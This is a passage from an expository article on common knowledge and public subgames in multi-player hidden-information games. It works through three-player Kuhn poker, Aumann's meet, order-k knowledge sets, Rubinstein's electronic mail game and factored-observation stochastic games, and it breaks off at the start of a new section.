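# Common knowledge and public subgames in multi-player games with hidden information

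## Games with hidden information and why ordinary subgames fail in them

A game has hidden information (or imperfect information) when some player must move without knowing everything that has happened so far. Poker is the standard example, since each player sees her own cards but not the others'. In chess both players see the whole board, so a player can analyse the current position without asking how it came about. A poker player cannot do this, because what she learns from a bet depends on which hands her opponent would have bet with, and that depends on what the opponent thought she might hold. Two ideas help to limit this regress and to divide a large game into pieces small enough to solve. Common knowledge is what all the players know, know that they all know, and so on without end. A public subgame is the part of a game that can follow a given series of events that all the players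 saw. The pieces are harder to fit back together when there are three or more players.

### Trees and information sets

The usual model is the extensive-form game, which is a tree of moves. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) describes its classical form. Play starts at the root, and each branch is a move. A history is the sequence of all moves, including chance moves, from the root to a given point. At each history that does not end the game, either a player or chance moves. Chance is treated as an extra participant whose probabilities everybody knows. At each end point, every player receives a payoff.

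A player's information set is a set of histories that she cannot tell apart, so when it is her turn she has to choose in the same way at all of them. Burch, Johanson and Bowling (2013) illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors in *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition*. Player 1 chooses first and keeps the choice secret, and player 2 then moves in a single information set that holds three histories, one each for rock, paper and scissors. In the classical model, a player has information sets only where she is to move. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, define them for every player at every history. This wider definition is useful here because players have to reason about what a waiting opponent knows.

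Most of the theory also assumes perfect recall, which means that no player ever forgets what she knew or did. Formally, all the histories in any one of a player's information sets contain the same sequence of her earlier information sets and actions.

### Three-player Kuhn poker

Most of the examples can use one small game, a three-player version of the toy poker game that Harold Kuhn invented in 1950. Abou Risk and Szafron (2010) added the third player in *Using Counterfactual Regret Minimization to Create Competitive Multiplayer Poker Agents*.

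The deck has four cards, numbered 1 to 4. Each player puts one chip into the pot (the ante) and receives one card, which only she sees. The fourth card stays out of play, face down. Player 1 acts first, then player 2, then player 3. As long as nobody has bet, a player may check (pass without betting) or bet one chip. Once somebody has bet, each of the others gets one turn to call by matching the chip or to fold and give up the pot. Nobody may raise. If both opponents fold, the bettor takes the pot. Otherwise the players who have not folded show their cards, and the highest card wins the pot. All players see every action.

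Ganzfried (2026) gives a sample hand in *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*. The players hold the 2, 3 and 4. Players 1 and 2 check, player 3 bets, player 1 folds and player 2 calls. Player 3 wins a pot of five chips, two of them her own, so she gains three. Player 1 loses one chip and player 2 loses two.

Chance can deal the cards in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways. Three digits are enough to name a deal: in 124, player 1 holds the 1, player 2 the 2 and player 3 the 4. A player who looks at her own card rules out most of the 24, but not all. Three cards could be in the next player's hand and then two in the last player's, so six deals remain possible. At the deal 124, before anybody has acted, the three players' information sets are these:

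| Player | Card she sees | Deals she thinks possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 123, 124, 132, 134, 142, 143 |
| 2 | 2 | 123, 124, 321, 324, 421, 423 |
| 3 | 4 | 124, 134, 214, 234, 314, 324 |

The betting never reveals a card before the end, so six deals remain possible for every player throughout the hand, though some may become unlikely. Each player can face four betting situations. Player 1, for example, may be opening the betting, answering a bet by player 3, or answering a bet by player 2 that player 3 has either folded to or called. Twelve situations times 24 deals give 288 histories at which a player must decide, and these form 48 information sets of six histories each. The betting can end in 13 ways, which adds 312 end points. With the deal at the root, the tree has 601 nodes.

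### Strategies, equilibrium and how to compute one

A behavioural strategy gives a probability for each action at every information set where the player moves. In three-player Kuhn poker, a player can hold any of four cards and face four betting situations, each with two options, so her strategy takes 16 numbers. She could instead choose at random among complete plans for the game, of which there are 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536. Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall gains nothing by doing this, because some behavioural strategy always produces the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

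Once everybody has a strategy, each history $h$ has a reach probability, the chance that play arrives there. It is a product with one factor for chance and one for each player:

$$\pi(h) = \pi_c(h)\,\pi_1(h)\,\pi_2(h)\,\pi_3(h)$$

Suppose the deal is 124, player 1 checks, player 2 bets, player 3 folds and player 1 calls. Chance contributes a factor of 1/24 to the probability of reaching this history. Player 1 contributes the product of her probabilities of checking and of later calling with the 1, and players 2 and 3 contribute one probability each. Under perfect recall, a player's own factor is the same at every history in her information set, so her beliefs about which history she is in depend only on chance and on how the others play.

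A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can raise her expected payoff by changing only her own strategy. Every finite game has at least one. In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs sum to zero at every end point, as in poker when the house takes no fee. General-sum games don't have this restriction.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy can expect at least her equilibrium payoff, whatever her opponent does. This does not hold with three players. Abou Risk and Szafron show why with a coin game in which three players stake a chip each and secretly choose heads or tails. If exactly two of them agree, they split the third player's chip; if all three agree, everybody takes her own chip back. Choosing at random with equal odds is an equilibrium in which all three break even on average. But if players 1 and 2 both switch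 to heads every time, player 3 loses an average of half a chip per round by sticking to her equilibrium strategy. A similar but smaller problem occurs in three-player Kuhn poker. *A Parameterized Family of Equilibrium Profiles for Three-Player Kuhn Poker* (Szafron, Gibson and Sturtevant, 2013) describes equilibria in which player 2 can shift up to 1/96 of a chip per hand from player 1 to player 3 without reducing her own payoff.

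The standard way to compute an equilibrium of a large two-player zero-sum game is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), an algorithm that plays the game against itself over many rounds. In each round it computes a counterfactual value for every action at every information set. This is the player's expected payoff from the action, weighted by the probability of reaching the information set, leaving out the probabilities of her own earlier actions. An action's regret is how much better it would have done than her strategy, summed over all rounds so far. In the next round she chooses among the actions with positive regret in proportion to their regret, or uniformly among all actions if none has positive regret. CFR outputs each player's average strategy over all rounds. In two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, these averages approach a Nash equilibrium, but this is not guaranteed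 with more players. After 100 million rounds, Abou Risk and Szafron had an approximate equilibrium of three-player Kuhn poker but not of three-player Leduc hold'em, a larger game with two betting rounds and a shared card.

Working on the whole tree at once takes a lot of computation, whatever the method. Li and Huang (2026) point out in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* that CFR needs more computation as the tree grows. One exact method, which writes the equilibrium conditions for the entire game as a single system of equations, failed to solve Kuhn poker in 24 hours, even though the game has only 601 nodes. Ganzfried cut the time to under 17 seconds by tightening the bounds on the variables.

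### Solving positions one at a time

A game without hidden information takes much less computation to solve, because one can use backward induction. This method, which goes back at least to Ernst Zermelo's work of 1912, starts at the last decisions, finds the best move at each, and uses the resulting payoffs to settle the decisions before them.

Suppose Kuhn poker is played with the cards face up, and the deal is 124. If player 1 checks, player 2 bets and player 3 folds, player 1 loses two chips by calling, because her 1 loses to the 2, and only her ante by folding. She folds, and player 2 gains two chips. One step earlier, player 3 faces the bet. She loses one chip if she folds and wins three if she calls with the 4, since player 1 will fold in that case too, so she calls. Player 2 therefore checks, because she would lose two chips by betting and only one by checking. We can work this out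 without considering the other 23 deals or player 1's reason for checking.

Brown and Sandholm (2017) observe in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that nearly every program for chess and Go has relied on this property. It saves a great deal of memory. Burch and colleagues estimate that cutting a game with *S* states halfway down gives a trunk and many subgames, each with only about √*S* states, and only one of these has to be in memory at a time. Researchers used such cuts to help solve checkers, which has 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> states. Two-player limit Texas hold'em is smaller, with 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> states, but researchers took years longer to essentially solve it, and they did so without decomposition.

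When the cards are face down again, backward induction fails at the first step. Suppose player 1 holds the 3 and has checked, player 2 has bet and player 3 has folded. If player 1 folds, she loses one chip. If she calls, she wins three when player 2 holds the 1 or the 2, and loses two when player 2 holds the 4. So she should call if the chance that player 2 has a lower card is above 1/5. That chance depends on how the others play. The six deals in her information set were equally likely at the start, but the other players' actions have changed their probabilities. Suppose that after a check player 2 bets with probability *b*<sub>1</sub> when she holds the 1, *b*<sub>2</sub> when she holds the 2 and *b*<sub>4</sub> when she holds the 4, and that player 3 calls with the 4 and folds anything lower, as she does in the equilibria of Szafron and colleagues.

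| Deal | Relative weight after the bet and the fold | Player 1's payoff if she calls |
|---|---|---|
| 312 | *b*<sub>1</sub> | +3 |
| 321 | *b*<sub>2</sub> | +3 |
| 314, 324 | 0 (player 3 would have called) | +3 |
| 341, 342 | *b*<sub>4</sub> each | −2 |

The chance that player 2 has the lower card is then (*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>) / (*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> + 2*b*<sub>4</sub>), which exceeds 1/5 exactly when *b*<sub>4</sub> is less than twice *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>. In those equilibria *b*<sub>4</sub> is exactly twice that sum. Whenever player 2 bluffs, player 1 is indifferent, and she calls half the time. Her decision depends on three numbers that player 2 chose earlier, at least two of which concern cards that player 2 does not hold. Player 2 had to choose those numbers with player 1's calls in mind, so one has to solve the position together with the play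 that led to it.

### Selten's subgame

Hidden information does not always have this effect. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten extended the backward argument to games in which some part can be analyzed separately from the rest. A subgame in this classical sense starts at a single history and contains everything that can follow it. Any information set with a history inside the subgame must lie entirely inside it. Once play reaches the subgame, the players' expected payoffs depend only on what they do there.

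Van Damme gives an example in which this works. Player 1 can end the game at once, with two units for each player, or openly choose to continue, in which case both players pick an action simultaneously. The simultaneous part has hidden information because neither player sees the other's choice, but both know everything that happened before it. One can therefore solve this part on its own. Its only equilibrium is worth three units to player 1, so she continues.

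Three-player Kuhn poker has no proper subgame, meaning one that starts after the root. The game has 288 histories at which a player must decide, and each belongs to an information set of six histories with the same betting but different deals. A subgame that started at one of the six would contain only continuations of that deal, so it would leave out the other five and split the information set. The end points offer no decisions to analyse, so the only subgame is the whole game.

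Selten used his subgames to define subgame-perfect equilibrium, a strategy profile that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. Every Nash equilibrium of Kuhn poker meets this requirement. Selten knew that his definition left difficulties in parts of a game that play does not reach. *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (Selten, 1975) proposed a stricter definition, which supposes that players make small mistakes, so that play reaches every information set with positive probability. This helps to decide which equilibria of the whole game are reasonable, but it does not provide a smaller part of the game that one could solve alone.

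Such a piece of the game would have to start from several histories at once, making it a forest rather than a single tree. Burch and colleagues use subgames of this kind. The six deals that player 1 thinks possible are not enough as starting points. If she holds the 1, one of those deals is 142, in which player 2 holds the 4 and cannot rule out 341, although player 1 knows that 341 is false. Including 341 also brings in the other players' information sets at 341, which contain further deals. It remains to determine where this chain stops and which larger sets of histories can serve as subgames.

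## What it means for something to be common knowledge among the players

Suppose the deal in three-player Kuhn poker is 124 and nobody has acted yet. Each player considers six deals possible, which makes 13 different deals across the three players. All three players therefore know that the true deal is one of these 13. But player 1 does not know that player 2 knows this. As far as player 1 can tell, the deal may be 132, in which case player 2 would hold the 3 and consider 231 possible, which is not one of the 13. For everybody to know that everybody knows that a set contains the true deal, the set must include all 24 deals.

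In game theory, a player knows whatever follows from the rules of the game and from what she has seen and done, however long it would take her to work it out. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (Berwanger and Mathew, 2014) describes this as knowledge in the sense of having information. Unlike a belief, such knowledge cannot be false. *Recent results on belief, knowledge and the epistemic foundations of game theory* (Battigalli and Bonanno, 1999) explains that if a person is also aware of what she knows and of what she does not know, then all the states can be divided into non-overlapping groups, each made up of states she cannot tell apart. This division is called a partition, and a player's information sets are such groups.

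An event is a set of histories, for example all those in which player 2 holds the 4. Let $I_i(h)$ be player $i$'s information set at the history $h$. She knows the event $F$ at $h$ if $F$ contains all of $I_i(h)$, so the histories at which she knows it are

$$K_i(F) = \{h : I_i(h) \subseteq F\}.$$

The event $K_i(F)$ that player $i$ knows $F$ is also a set of histories, so the other players may or may not know it. Let $E(F)$ be the event that everybody knows $F$, which is the set of histories that lie in $K_i(F)$ for every player $i$.

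### Four definitions that agree

The best-known definition of common knowledge is an infinite list. The event $F$ is common knowledge at $h$ if everybody knows $F$ there, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on:

$$h \in E(F), \quad h \in E(E(F)), \quad h \in E(E(E(F))), \ \ldots$$

Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues (2021), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, use an intersection to express the same idea. They start with everything that every member of a group knows, keep only what every member knows that every member knows, and repeat this step without end.

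Nobody can check an infinite list item by item. *Convention* (1969), an early and influential account of common knowledge by the philosopher David Lewis, derives the list from a single state of affairs. Everybody has reason to believe that this state of affairs holds, and it indicates to everybody both that everybody has reason to believe this and that $F$ is true. People who trust one another's reasoning can then derive as many levels as they like. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives a simple example in which two people are both present when something happens and see each other there.

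The formal counterpart of Lewis's idea is a fixed point. An event $S$ is self-evident if everybody knows $S$ whenever it occurs, that is, if $S \subseteq E(S)$. Then $F$ is common knowledge at $h$ if some self-evident event contains $h$ and lies inside $F$. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses put this as an equation in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). The event that $F$ is common knowledge is the largest $X$ that satisfies

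$$X = E(F \cap X).$$

The word "largest" matters because the empty set always satisfies the equation too.

Aumann's own definition works directly with partitions. One partition is coarser than another if it merges some of the groups without splitting any. Among all the partitions that are at least as coarse as every player's, one is the finest, and Aumann calls it the finest common coarsening, or meet. An event is common knowledge at $h$ if it contains the whole group of the meet to which $h$ belongs. Rasmusen (2009), in *Notes on Common Knowledge*, illustrates this with seven states and two players, Alpha and Beta:

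| Partition | Groups |
|---|---|
| Alpha | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} |
| Beta | {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5, 6, 7} |
| Finest common coarsening | {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7} |

Let $F$ be the event {1, 2, 3, 7}. In state 1 both players know $F$. But Alpha cannot rule out state 2, and in state 2 Beta could not rule out state 4, which is outside $F$. So Alpha does not know that Beta knows $F$, which means $F$ is not common knowledge in state 1. Aumann's definition gives the same result directly, because $F$ does not contain the whole group {1, 2, 3, 4}.

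Finally, one can draw a graph with a point for each history and a line between two points whenever at least one player cannot tell them apart. The connected component of $h$ is the set of points reachable from $h$ along these lines. An event is common knowledge at $h$ if it contains this component. *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) uses a hypergraph with the same components, in which each information set is a single edge that may join more than two points.

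The graph shows why the definitions agree. Everybody knows $F$ at $h$ exactly when $F$ contains $h$ and all its neighbours. Everybody knows that everybody knows $F$ exactly when $F$ also contains the neighbours' neighbours. Level $m$ of the list therefore holds exactly when $F$ contains every history within $m$ steps of $h$, and all the levels hold exactly when $F$ contains the whole component of $h$. If there are finitely many histories, only finitely many levels add a new condition.

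The component is also self-evident, because every information set that touches it lies inside it. It is the smallest self-evident event containing $h$, because any such event must also contain the neighbours of $h$, then their neighbours, and so on through the entire component. The components divide up all the histories without splitting any player's information set, so they form a common coarsening of the players' partitions. No common coarsening can be finer, because a group that contains only part of a component would split some information set. Aumann proved the link between chains and the common coarsening for two people, and Berwanger and Mathew give the version with self-evident events for any number of players.

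The component of $h$ is the common-knowledge set at $h$. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, define it as the smallest set of histories that is commonly known to contain the true history. In three-player Kuhn poker it always has 24 histories, one for each deal, all with the betting so far. It does not depend on the players' strategies. If player 3 always calls with the 4, the deals 314 and 324 have probability zero after she folds, but they stay in the set because the rules allowed her to fold.

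Aumann used the common coarsening, or meet, to prove that two people with the same prior probabilities cannot agree to disagree. Suppose it is common knowledge that person 1 now gives some event $A$ the probability $q_1$ and that person 2 gives it $q_2$. The group of the meet that contains the true state consists of whole information sets of person 1. $A$ has probability $q_1$ in each of these sets, and therefore in the whole group. The same argument with person 2's information sets shows that $A$ has probability $q_2$ in the group, so $q_1 = q_2$.

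Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event without those probabilities being common knowledge. In Aumann's counterexample there are four equally likely states, α, β, γ and δ. Person 1 can tell only whether the state is in {α, β} or in {γ, δ}, and person 2 only whether it is in {α, β, γ} or is δ. The event $A$ consists of α and δ, and the true state is α. Person 1 gives $A$ probability 1/2, person 2 gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's probability. But person 2 cannot rule out γ, where person 1 would think δ possible and would not know whether person 2's probability was 1/3 or 1. Person 2 therefore does not know that person 1 knows person 2's probability.

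### What players know while they wait

All of these definitions need information sets for the players who are not acting as well as for the one who is. A classical game tree has them only for the acting player, so it does not specify what players 2 and 3 know in Kuhn poker while player 1 opens the betting.

Burch and colleagues fill the gap with augmented information sets. For each player and each history, they list the information sets at which she has had a turn and the actions she took there. Two histories belong to the same augmented information set if these lists are the same. In rock-paper-scissors, player 1's list depends on whether she chose rock, paper or scissors, so she gets three augmented sets of one history each, although she never moves again. Augmented sets also ensure that if a waiting player cannot yet tell two histories apart, a subgame that includes one includes the other.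 Classical information sets alone don't guarantee this.

However, a player's list stays empty until her first turn. In three-player Kuhn poker, player 2's augmented information set at the start contains the root and all 24 deals, as if she had not looked at her card. Player 3's contains 73 histories: those 25 and the 48 in which player 1 has just checked or bet. By this rule, player 3 does not know that player 1 has bet until her own turn, even though everyone can see the bet. Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý (2019), in *Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games*, call an information set thick if it contains both a history and a continuation of it. Kovařík and colleagues describe a similar distortion in limit Texas hold'em. Along one line of play, they would expect the publicly visible events to mark off 12 stages, but augmented information sets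 give only five, which do not match the betting rounds.

Economists worked on the same problem earlier. Bonanno (1994), in *Information, rational beliefs and equilibrium refinements*, tries to give every player as much information as the tree allows. At each point, a player has a set of end points that she cannot yet rule out. At the root, this set contains every end point, and at an end point it contains only that one. When she is to move, it contains every end point that can be reached from her information set. After her own move, she remembers what she chose. While others move, she learns that play has reached a certain point only if none of her later information sets contains both continuations of that point and continuations of other points. Otherwise she learns nothing.

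Player 2 does not learn her card in Kuhn poker under these rules either, because each of her later information sets mixes six deals. Bonanno notes that the rules give the maximum information only across all extensive games, and that finer information is possible in narrower classes. In *Synchronic Information, Knowledge and Common Knowledge in Extensive Games*, Battigalli and Bonanno (1999) study one such class: games with perfect recall of the kind that von Neumann and Morgenstern defined in 1944, in which all the histories in an information set have the same length. For each player, they construct a partition of the whole tree and show that it is the finest one with four natural properties. These partitions give a new characterization of the meet, and so of what is common knowledge at every point of the tree.

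Šustr and colleagues point out that there are many other choices between the finest partition and the augmented sets. The classical tree doesn't determine which is right, since Kovařík and colleagues give two games with the same classical tree in which the waiting players know different things. A better solution is to include what each player observes, and when, in the game's description. A player's information set then consists of all histories in which she has made the same observations and taken the same actions. Berwanger and Mathew use this definition, and so do Zhang and Sandholm. In Kuhn poker, where every player sees her card before the betting starts, it gives the familiar sets of six histories.

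### Counting the levels of knowledge

Some histories in a common-knowledge set are much further from the true one than others. Zhang and Sandholm (2021) measure this distance with order-$k$ knowledge sets. For an information set $I$, the order-$k$ set $I^k$ contains every history reachable from $I$ in at most $k-1$ steps, where each step moves between two histories in the same information set of some player. So $I^1$ is $I$ itself. In a two-player game, a player who knows that the true history is in $I$ also knows that her opponent knows that it is in $I^2$, that her opponent knows that she knows that it is in $I^3$, and so on.

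Two-player Kuhn poker has three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, and each player receives one of them. There are six deals. Write KJ for the deal in which player 1 holds the king and player 2 the jack. If player 1 looks at her card and finds the king, the knowledge sets are these:

| Order | Deals | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | KJ, KQ | 2 |
| 2 | KJ, KQ, QJ, JQ | 4 |
| 3 | KJ, KQ, QJ, JQ, QK, JK | 6 |

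If player 2 holds the jack, she thinks KJ and QJ are possible, and if she holds the queen, she thinks KQ and JQ are possible. Order 2 therefore adds QJ and JQ. In QJ, player 1 would hold the queen and could not rule out QK. In JQ, player 1 would hold the jack and could not rule out JK. Order 3 therefore adds QK and JK, which completes the list.

The order-2 set contains exactly the deals in which player 2 does not hold the king. Both players know that she does not hold it, and player 1 knows that she knows this. But player 2 does not know that player 1 knows it. If she holds the jack, for instance, she must consider that player 1 might hold the queen, worry that she has the king, and fold to a bluff. So the deal QK matters to the analysis even though both players know it is not the actual deal.

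In the three-player game with four cards, suppose player 1 holds the 1. The order-1 set has six deals. In these deals, players 2 and 3 may each hold the 2, the 3 or the 4. Player 2's information sets for those cards contain 18 deals, and so do player 3's. Every deal is in at least one of these two groups because players 2 and 3 cannot both hold the 1, so the order-2 set has all 24 deals. The same is true whichever card player 1 holds. Without player 3's information sets, the order-1, order-2 and order-3 sets would have 6, 18 and 24 deals, so including player 3 shortens the chain by one step.

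Other games have much longer chains. In an example by Zhang and Sandholm, chance picks a whole number $n$ between 1 and $N$. Player 1 sees $n/2$ and player 2 sees $(n+1)/2$, both rounded down. Player 1 cannot tell 50 from 51, and player 2 cannot tell 49 from 50 or 51 from 52. If $N$ is 100 and the number is 50, the order-1 set for player 1 is {50, 51}, the order-2 set is {49, 50, 51, 52}, and each further order adds one number at each end. At order 50 the set contains all 100 numbers. Both players know that the number is close to 50, but it is not common knowledge that the number isn't 1. Long chains are one reason to consider search methods that use only low orders of knowledge.

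### Pairs and larger groups

Common knowledge is always relative to a particular group of players. Adding a player to the group adds lines to the graph and removes none, so the common-knowledge set can only stay the same or grow. In Rasmusen's example, a third player, Gamma, can tell states 1, 2, 3 and 4 apart but not 5, 6 and 7. The finest common coarsening for Alpha and Gamma is {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6, 7}. The event {1, 2, 3, 7} contains {1, 2}, so it is common knowledge between them in state 1, but it stops being common knowledge when Beta joins the group.

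In that case one could have found the problem by looking at Alpha and Beta alone. This does not always work. Take four states, *w*, *a*, *b* and *c*, and three players who can each tell all the states apart except for one pair:

| Player | States she confuses |
|---|---|
| 1 | *w* and *a* |
| 2 | *a* and *b* |
| 3 | *b* and *c* |

Suppose the true state is *w*, and consider {*w*, *a*, *b*}, the event that the state is not *c*. For players 1 and 2, the common-knowledge set at *w* is {*w*, *a*, *b*}. For players 1 and 3 it is {*w*, *a*}, because player 3 would recognise *a*. For players 2 and 3 it is {*w*}, because both would recognise *w*. The event contains all three sets, so it is common knowledge in every pair. For the whole group, however, the chain runs from *w* through *a* and *b* to *c*, so the event is not common knowledge.

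The failure appears at the third level. At *w*, everybody knows that the state is not *c*, and everybody knows that everybody knows it. But player 1 considers *a* possible, in *a* player 2 would consider *b* possible, and in *b* player 3 would consider *c* possible. So player 1 does not know that player 2 knows that player 3 knows that the state is not *c*. Checking pairs of players cannot reveal this failure because it involves all three. In a game with three or more players, one has to build the common-knowledge set from all the players' information sets at once.

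### The electronic mail game

Two players can have 17 levels of knowledge about something without it being common knowledge. Halpern and Moses discuss an old puzzle in which two generals can win only if they attack together, and they communicate by messengers whom the enemy may capture. Each messenger who gets through adds a level of knowledge, but no number of them makes the plan common knowledge. The economist Ariel Rubinstein turned the puzzle into a game with exact payoffs in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989).

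Two players each choose A or B. The state is *a* or *b*, and *b* has a probability $r$ below 1/2. The payoffs satisfy $L > M > 0$:

| State | Both choose A | Both choose B | They choose differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | $M$ each | 0 each | $-L$ for the player with B, 0 for the other |
| *b* | 0 each | $M$ each | $-L$ for the player with B, 0 for the other |

The players want to choose A together in state *a* and B together in state *b*, and a player who chooses B alone gets a low payoff. Only player 1 learns the state. If it is *b*, her computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, which confirms it. Player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of being lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent.

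Each situation can be written as a pair of counts, with player 1's first. State *a* gives (0, 0). State *b* gives (1, 0) if the first message gets lost, (1, 1) if the reply gets lost, then (2, 1), (2, 2) and so on. Player 2 cannot tell (0, 0) from (1, 0), player 1 cannot tell (1, 0) from (1, 1), and player 2 cannot tell (1, 1) from (2, 1). The situations therefore form an endless chain that starts at state *a*. The pair (9, 9) is 18 steps from *a*, so 17 levels of "everybody knows" hold there for the fact that the state is *b*, but that fact is still not common knowledge, and more messages would not make it so.

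Rubinstein proved that in the only equilibrium in which player 1 chooses A in state *a*, both players choose A whatever their counts. The proof moves along the chain:

1. If player 2's count is 0, either the state is *a*, which has probability $1-r$, or it is *b* and the first message got lost, which has probability $r\varepsilon$. State *a* is far more likely, and player 1 chooses A there, so player 2 chooses A.
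2. If player 1's count is 1, either her message got lost, with probability $\varepsilon$, or it arrived and the reply got lost, with probability $(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon$. The chance that her own message got lost is therefore $1/(2-\varepsilon)$, which is more than one half. In that case player 2's count is 0 and he chooses A. Choosing B would give her less than zero on average, since $L$ is greater than $M$. Choosing A gives her exactly zero, so she does that.
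3. The same calculation applies to player 2 with a count of 1, to player 1 with a count of 2, and so on without end. The player always thinks it more likely than not that her last message got lost, in which case the other player is one step closer to *a* and chooses A.

With $M = 2$, $L = 3$ and a loss rate of 1%, for example, a player who chose B in step 2 or later would lose at least 0.51 on average. The players therefore get nothing in state *b*, just as they would without the mail system. If the state were common knowledge, they could get $M$ every time. A finite number of levels of knowledge, however large, can lead to a completely different outcome than common knowledge would. Rubinstein found this paradoxical and doubted that real people who saw a count of 17 would still choose A.

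Dov Monderer and Dov Samet's *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989) keeps every level of knowledge in the list but replaces knowledge with belief of at least some probability $p$. An event $F$ is common $p$-belief at a state if that state belongs to some event $S$ such that, whenever $S$ occurs, every player assigns a probability of at least $p$ to each of $S$ and $F$. This is the fixed-point definition with high probability in place of certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* presents common belief as the result of weakening the assumptions in Lewis's account.

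By this measure, the mail game never comes close to common knowledge. In any set $S$ of situations where the state is *b*, one situation is nearest to *a*. One of the players cannot distinguish it from the situation just before it in the chain. She considers that earlier situation, which is outside $S$, more likely, so she gives $S$ a probability below one half. Even after a thousand messages, then, it is not common $p$-belief that the state is *b* for any $p$ of one half or more.

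Suppose instead that player 1's computer sends one message in state *b* and player 2's computer sends no confirmation. When the message arrives, player 2 knows the state, and player 1 believes with probability $1-\varepsilon$ that it arrived. The state is then common $(1-\varepsilon)$-belief, although player 1 does not know that player 2 knows it. In one equilibrium, player 1 chooses B whenever the state is *b*, and player 2 chooses B whenever he gets the message. Player 1 expects $(1-\varepsilon)M - \varepsilon L$ from B and zero from A, so with $M = 2$ and $L = 3$ she is willing to choose B as long as the loss rate is below 40%. The players have fewer levels of knowledge than at (9, 9), but they coordinate almost every time when $\varepsilon$ is small.

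Monderer and Samet proved that any equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are common knowledge can be approximated when the payoffs are instead, with high probability, common $p$-belief for a $p$ close to 1. There are then strategies that nearly always lead to the same behaviour as the equilibrium, and no player can gain more than a small amount by departing from them.

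## Public information and how it differs from common knowledge

When a dealer turns a card face up, all the players see it and see one another looking at it, so they can establish that the card is common knowledge without tracing chains of information sets. Kovařík and colleagues call information public among a group of players if each of them received it in a way that openly shows it to be common knowledge. Speaking aloud to the group or moving a piece on a board makes information public in this way.

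Whether something is public therefore depends on how the players learned it as well as on what they know. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a traveller who knows a friend would happily collect her from the airport. The friend knows she would be glad of the lift, but she should probably take a taxi unless the two have talked about it.

Public information is always common knowledge, but not all common knowledge is made public. Players can also infer it from the rules and their private observations. Distinguishing the two exactly requires a model that specifies who observes what, and when.

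### Factored-observation stochastic games

Kovařík and colleagues proposed such a model, the factored-observation stochastic game. Sokota and colleagues chose it for games in which all players share the same payoff because it treats public knowledge in a principled way. Formally, a game of this kind is a tuple with eight parts:

| Part | Meaning | In three-player Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{N}$ | the players | players 1, 2 and 3 |
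| $\mathcal{W}$ | the possible states of the world | the deal and the betting so far |
| $p$ | who acts in each state | nobody during the deal, then one player at a time |
| $w^{\text{init}}$ | the initial state | the table before the deal |
| $\mathcal{A}$ | the joint actions, one for each player | the acting player checks, bets, calls or folds, and the others do nothing |
| $\mathcal{T}$ | the probability of each next state, given the current state and the actions | 1/24 for each deal, then certainty |
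| $\mathcal{R}$ | the reward of each player at each step | chips won or lost at the end |
| $\mathcal{O}$ | what the players observe at each step | their own cards and all the betting |

The observation function $\mathcal{O}$ distinguishes this model from older ones. It consists of a private part $\mathcal{O}_{\text{priv}(i)}$ for each player $i$ and a single public part, $\mathcal{O}_{\text{pub}}$.

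At each step, the active players choose their actions simultaneously. The world then moves to a new state, and each player receives the public observation and her own private observation, which she can tell apart. She also receives a reward, but may not learn how large it is. For example, a thief who steals a wallet may not look inside until later.

A player's information state is the sequence of everything she has observed and done so far, which determines her information set. The public state is the sequence of public observations alone, and the term also covers the set of histories that share this sequence. Take the start of a hand of three-player Kuhn poker:

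| Step | Public observation | Private observations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance deals 124 | everybody has a card | player 1 sees the 1, player 2 the 2, player 3 the 4 |
| Player 1 checks | player 1 checked | none |
| Player 2 bets | player 2 bet | none |

Player 3's information state consists of her 4, the check and the bet, and is consistent with six deals. The public state contains only the check and the bet, so it is consistent with all 24 deals.

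Each public state extends an earlier one by a single observation, so the public states form a tree, called the public tree. It is usually much smaller than the game tree. In three-player Kuhn poker, the 288 histories at which a player must decide belong to 12 public states, one for each betting situation. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) counts 9,487 histories and 468 public states in two-player Leduc hold'em.

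Every player's information state includes all the public observations, so two histories that a player cannot tell apart belong to the same public state. For each player, a public state is therefore a union of whole information sets, which means it contains the common-knowledge set of each of its histories. In three-player Kuhn poker, the public state and the common-knowledge set are the same.

Labelling some observations as public does not affect how anyone can play. If the label is removed and each player receives the same observations privately, the game becomes a partially observable stochastic game, which is an older model. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the players still know the same things and have the same choices. But the public states become much larger, because only the passing of time is now public. For example, after the deal and two actions in Kuhn poker, the betting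 may have gone check-check, check-bet, bet-fold or bet-call. These are four public states of 24 histories each, and removing the label merges them into one public state of 96 histories. The common-knowledge sets still have 24 histories each, but finding them now requires comparing information sets.

### Four possible deals

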